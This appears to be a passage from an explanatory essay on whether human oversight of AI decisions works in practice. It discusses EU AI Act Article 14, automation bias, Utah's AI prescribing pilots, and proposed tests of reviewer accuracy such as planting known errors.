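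Stubbornness does less harm in a reviewer than in a doctor treating a patient. A developer already has the model's answer, so if a reviewer wrongly rejects it, someone else can examine the disagreement. There is no disagreement to reveal the error when she wrongly accepts it. Recording her first judgment also preserves a correction if she later changes her mind.

This doesn't show which disagreements the human is right about, and the reviewer has to do the whole check before she gets any help. OpenAI's contractors took about 50 minutes to write a critique of a piece of code that was usually short. Reviewers who know an AI's answer is coming may also put less effort into their own, as the kidney doctors perhaps did.

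## What rules on human oversight can reasonably ask

Laws that require a person to oversee an AI system seldom state how many of its errors that person has to catch. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, for example, requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems under the Act include software that screens job applicants.

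### What Article 14 requires

The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires, among other things, that the people who oversee a system understand its abilities and limits well enough to notice when it goes wrong. This is a lot to ask, since years of reading X-rays didn't teach radiologists which of an AI's predictions to distrust, and a system's weaknesses can change with each new version.

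Article 14 also requires overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output too much. Being aware of the bias is easier than resisting it, and teaching people about it solved only part of the problem in Skitka's flight simulations. Article 14 has no matching warning about rejecting good advice, which was the kidney doctors' more common mistake.

Overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly, to ignore, override or reverse it in any situation, and to stop the system safely. An override and a stop button are the easiest parts to build and inspect. But stopping the AI is practical only if someone else can do its work. A breast-screening programme that had dropped most second readings, as in MASAI, would have to find radiologists to resume them.

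The rule is stricter for systems that identify people from a distance, such as face-recognition cameras. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law can waive this for policing and border control. Separate checks should help more than the second crew members in Skitka's study did, because those crews worked together. The same blurry photograph could still mislead both people.

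Most of these duties fall on the company that makes the system. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, call this division of responsibility between makers and users asymmetric. A maker can put a warning about automation bias on the screen, but the hospital decides how many scans a radiologist must read per hour.

The EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were postponed by the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026 according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses named in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate. The delay was partly meant to allow time for technical standards to be finished first, according to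 Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. Those standards could still specify how to test whether oversight works.

### Green's objection and the reply to it

Ben Green surveyed 41 government policies that require human oversight of algorithms. According to Margondai and colleagues' summary, Green argues that people largely cannot do what these policies require, so the policies create a false sense of security and legitimise flawed systems. Fink has applied this argument to Article 14's requirement that oversight be effective.

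Suppose a council buys software that wrongly refuses 8% of benefit claims. An official must approve each refusal, but has three minutes per claim and no information beyond what the software has. When a claimant is wrongly refused, the council can point to the official's signature, and the supplier can say that its product only gave advice. The official gets the blame despite having the least power to fix the software. The human check may also have helped the supplier win the contract, if councillors would have rejected a fully automatic system.

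A more accurate AI can make careful checking harder to sustain. The economist Gérard Cachon, quoted by Wharton Human AI Research, argues that it costs more to motivate careful inspection when errors are rare. If a thorough check takes ten minutes and the AI is wrong in 10% of cases, a reviewer who catches every error finds one every 100 minutes. If the AI is wrong in 1% of cases, she finds one about every 17 hours, and her employer pays for all the checks in between.

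The experiments support a milder version of Green's claim. Reviewers do catch some errors, but committees without AI help missed most of Gemini's errors, and committees with it missed more. A law that relies on reviewers to stop harmful decisions needs them to catch many more errors than these committees did.

Defenders of oversight can reply that some of its purposes don't require the human to be more accurate than the AI. One is *contestability*, people's ability to challenge a decision. A claimant who appeals may know something that was missing from the file, so appeals bring a human cases worth reviewing, even when the AI was confident. Another purpose is to let someone stop the AI. A manager who sees complaints rising can switch the software off even if they can't judge individual claims more accurately than it does.

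Oversight also makes someone accountable for the result, but that person has to do more than sign a form. Margondai and colleagues describe a standard called *meaningful human control*, which requires that the system respond to human reasons and that its results be traceable to people who properly understand the system.

This reply is a good argument for appeals, legal liability and an off switch, but a much weaker one for having someone approve every routine decision. The experiments give most reason to doubt that kind of oversight.

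### Utah's acne prescriptions

In October 2026, Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health writes first prescriptions for acne. Adults fill in a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles. The AI can prescribe only approved skin treatments, such as tretinoin cream. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, fixed rules called hard stops require it to turn away or refer some patients, including anyone who is pregnant or has severe acne.

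The pilot reduces doctors' involvement in three stages, which ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) sets out.

| Stage | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two doctors approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | One doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Rest of the pilot | A doctor reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every referral and side effect |

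Some accounts, including ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), describe the last stage as a weekly sample, but the state's description also says monthly. To advance, Nolla needs 95% agreement with the doctors, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The state also requires that the AI miss no hard stops.

In stage 2, doctors can no longer block a bad prescription before it reaches the patient. To justify that change, the state would need to know how many prescriptions they blocked in stage 1 and how many of those were actually wrong. The absence of adverse events can't be used to judge the AI alone, because two doctors approved everything the patients received. Even for the AI and doctors together, no serious events in 100 patients is compatible with a true rate as high as 3%. The state also may not yet know whether the treatments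 helped, because stage 1 can end after four weeks and acne creams often take six to eight weeks to work.

The agreement rate can also be misleading, because doctors who see the AI's prescription before judging it may simply go along with it. For at least some patients, the two doctors could each write a prescription before seeing the AI's. If they chose the same treatment as each other 85% of the time but approved 95% of the AI's choices, they might be deferring to the AI in some cases or accepting reasonable alternatives. Their reasons for each disagreement would help show which. Disagreements also differ greatly in importance, since giving tretinoin to a pregnant patient matters far more than choosing a slightly stronger cream than the doctor would.

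How the state counts doctors' agreement with the AI could decide whether it passes. In Utah's earlier pilot with the company Doctronic, an AI recommended repeat prescriptions and doctors reviewed them. ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations* reports that the first doctor agreed with 91% of the AI's recommended renewals. But Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives 97%, counting renewals that either the first or a second doctor thought appropriate. Only the second figure would meet Nolla's 95% threshold.

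In stage 2, the AI prescribes alone and a doctor checks every case, so this stage should produce the pilot's best evidence about the AI's own errors. Before checking only a sample of cases, the state would need to know that the doctors recognise these errors and that a week's delay in catching them does little harm. The delay usually matters little if a cream irritates the skin, but it could matter more if the AI mistook a skin cancer for acne.

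A 10% sample will usually catch common problems but can easily miss rare ones. If the AI wrote 1,000 prescriptions a month and ten contained a serious error, the sample would miss all ten in about one month out of three. Reviewing every side effect helps only when somebody reports it. Doctors could instead review a larger share of unusual cases, as long as they corrected for this when estimating the overall error rate.

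The pilot has some sensible protections. After a severe adverse event, the AI must stop prescribing on its own and doctors go back to reviewing everything. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from excluding its liability for harm in its terms of service, which addresses part of Green's objection. But every prescription also goes out under a doctor's licence, including the roughly 90% in stage 3 that a doctor may never read. This is fair to the doctor only if she can change the AI's rules or stop it.

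None of the Doctronic pilot's three stages includes patients whom doctors treat without AI, so the pilot can't show whether the AI does better or worse than ordinary care. Some of its patients might otherwise have had no treatment, and for them the relevant comparison would be with going untreated. After about three months, Utah had heard of no serious safety incidents but had no robust evidence of benefits, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

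### Three views of the human's role

Many doctors' organisations want a human to keep the final say. The American College of Physicians (2026) wrote to Utah's medical licensing board asking it to preserve physician oversight of repeat prescriptions. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that the board had already recommended suspending the Doctronic pilot. The best argument for giving doctors the final say is that they may know or notice something about a patient that isn't in the record, and may stop a rare but disastrous mistake before software repeats it on thousands of people. This argument would be much weaker if trials with real patients found that doctors' final decisions were less accurate than the AI's and no less likely to cause severe harm.

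Others would let AI decide wherever it is measurably better. Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues argue in the medical journal *JAMA* that AI alone will probably soon outperform both doctors and doctors using AI on five tasks, including diagnosis and prescribing. According to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), their evidence includes 159 simulated consultations in which a Google system prescribed appropriate treatment in 90% of cases, versus 37% for primary care doctors.

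If the AI is better, each wrong override harms a patient for the sake of a rule, which is a serious reason to remove the rule. But the Google result compares AI alone with unaided doctors, and nearly all the evidence comes from written cases or simulations. Two of the paper's four authors also have commercial interests in AI care. The age of the evidence doesn't count against their argument, because newer models may well be better than the ones they cite. Worse outcomes for real patients would count against it, as would a lower error rate accompanied by more deaths.

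A third position would keep human oversight for questions of value and for errors that AI checkers share. For example, someone has to decide how much worse a missed illness is than a false alarm, which can't be determined from accuracy scores. A second AI can't catch an error that it also makes, but a person might, since the human committees in Shi and colleagues' study made somewhat different mistakes from the models.

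To test this position, researchers could take errors that two different AI checkers had both missed and measure how many of them people caught and how many false alarms they raised. If people caught hardly any, or if a third AI caught just as many, there would be little reason to keep people as error-checkers. That result wouldn't undermine the argument about values, which would be weaker if people accepted the AI's judgments about what matters as readily as reviewers accept its factual claims, or if patients' own preferences could settle the question without a professional.

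An institution can choose among these positions task by task. Utah's regulator says it is less willing to test AI where a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo. By that standard, mild acne is one of the easiest cases for letting AI decide, and success there would be weak evidence for letting it make chemotherapy decisions.

### Tests an institution could run

Margondai and colleagues propose that regulators set standards for how well the human and AI perform together, measured for example by the share of errors they detect, instead of only requiring that a human be present. An institution would then have to measure how well its oversight works.

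Rules on human oversight should start by asking for a comparison of unaided experts, assisted experts and the AI alone on similar cases. A hospital can first run the AI without showing doctors its output, so that both are scored on the same patients, and then show the output to doctors for a random share of later patients. To reliably distinguish assisted experts who are right 82% of the time from an AI that is right 85% of the time, the hospital would need about 2,400 cases for each, or fewer if both judged the same cases. Someone also has to establish the right answers, and a new version of the AI may make the results out of date.

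The average should come with separate figures for the cases the AI gets right and the cases it gets wrong. With only the second figure, a reviewer who rejected everything would look excellent. A good AI makes too few errors to measure precisely how often reviewers correct them. If it made 50 errors and reviewers corrected 18, the true correction rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 23% to 49%.

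Inserting known errors gets around this shortage. Margondai and colleagues recommend it as a way to catch reviewers who approve everything. A clinic could add invented patients with wrong prescriptions to the review queue, so that no real patient is at risk. If one case in 200 is planted and a doctor reviews 50 cases a day, she sees about 60 planted cases a year, enough to estimate roughly what share she catches. However, planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. Reviewers who know about them may also start rejecting good advice, and if planted cases are too common, reviewers will check more carefully than they would in ordinary work.

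Unaided skill needs its own test, before the AI is introduced and at regular intervals afterward. A single before-and-after comparison, like the Polish colonoscopy study, can't show whether doctors lost skill or paid less attention. Margondai and colleagues cite research finding that airline pilots who relied on automation largely kept their manual flying skills but got worse at diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. A test of doctors should therefore also measure whether they notice a problem that nobody has pointed out.

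Testing doctors on old cases avoids withholding a useful AI from patients, but doctors may concentrate harder in a test than in everyday work. Switching the AI off during sessions with real patients is more realistic, but those patients lose any benefit it provides. A small clinic could not afford these tests for every product it buys. Regulators could require suppliers to pool results from many clinics and let outside auditors check them, although pooled results could still hide a clinic where reviewers have stopped checking the AI's output.
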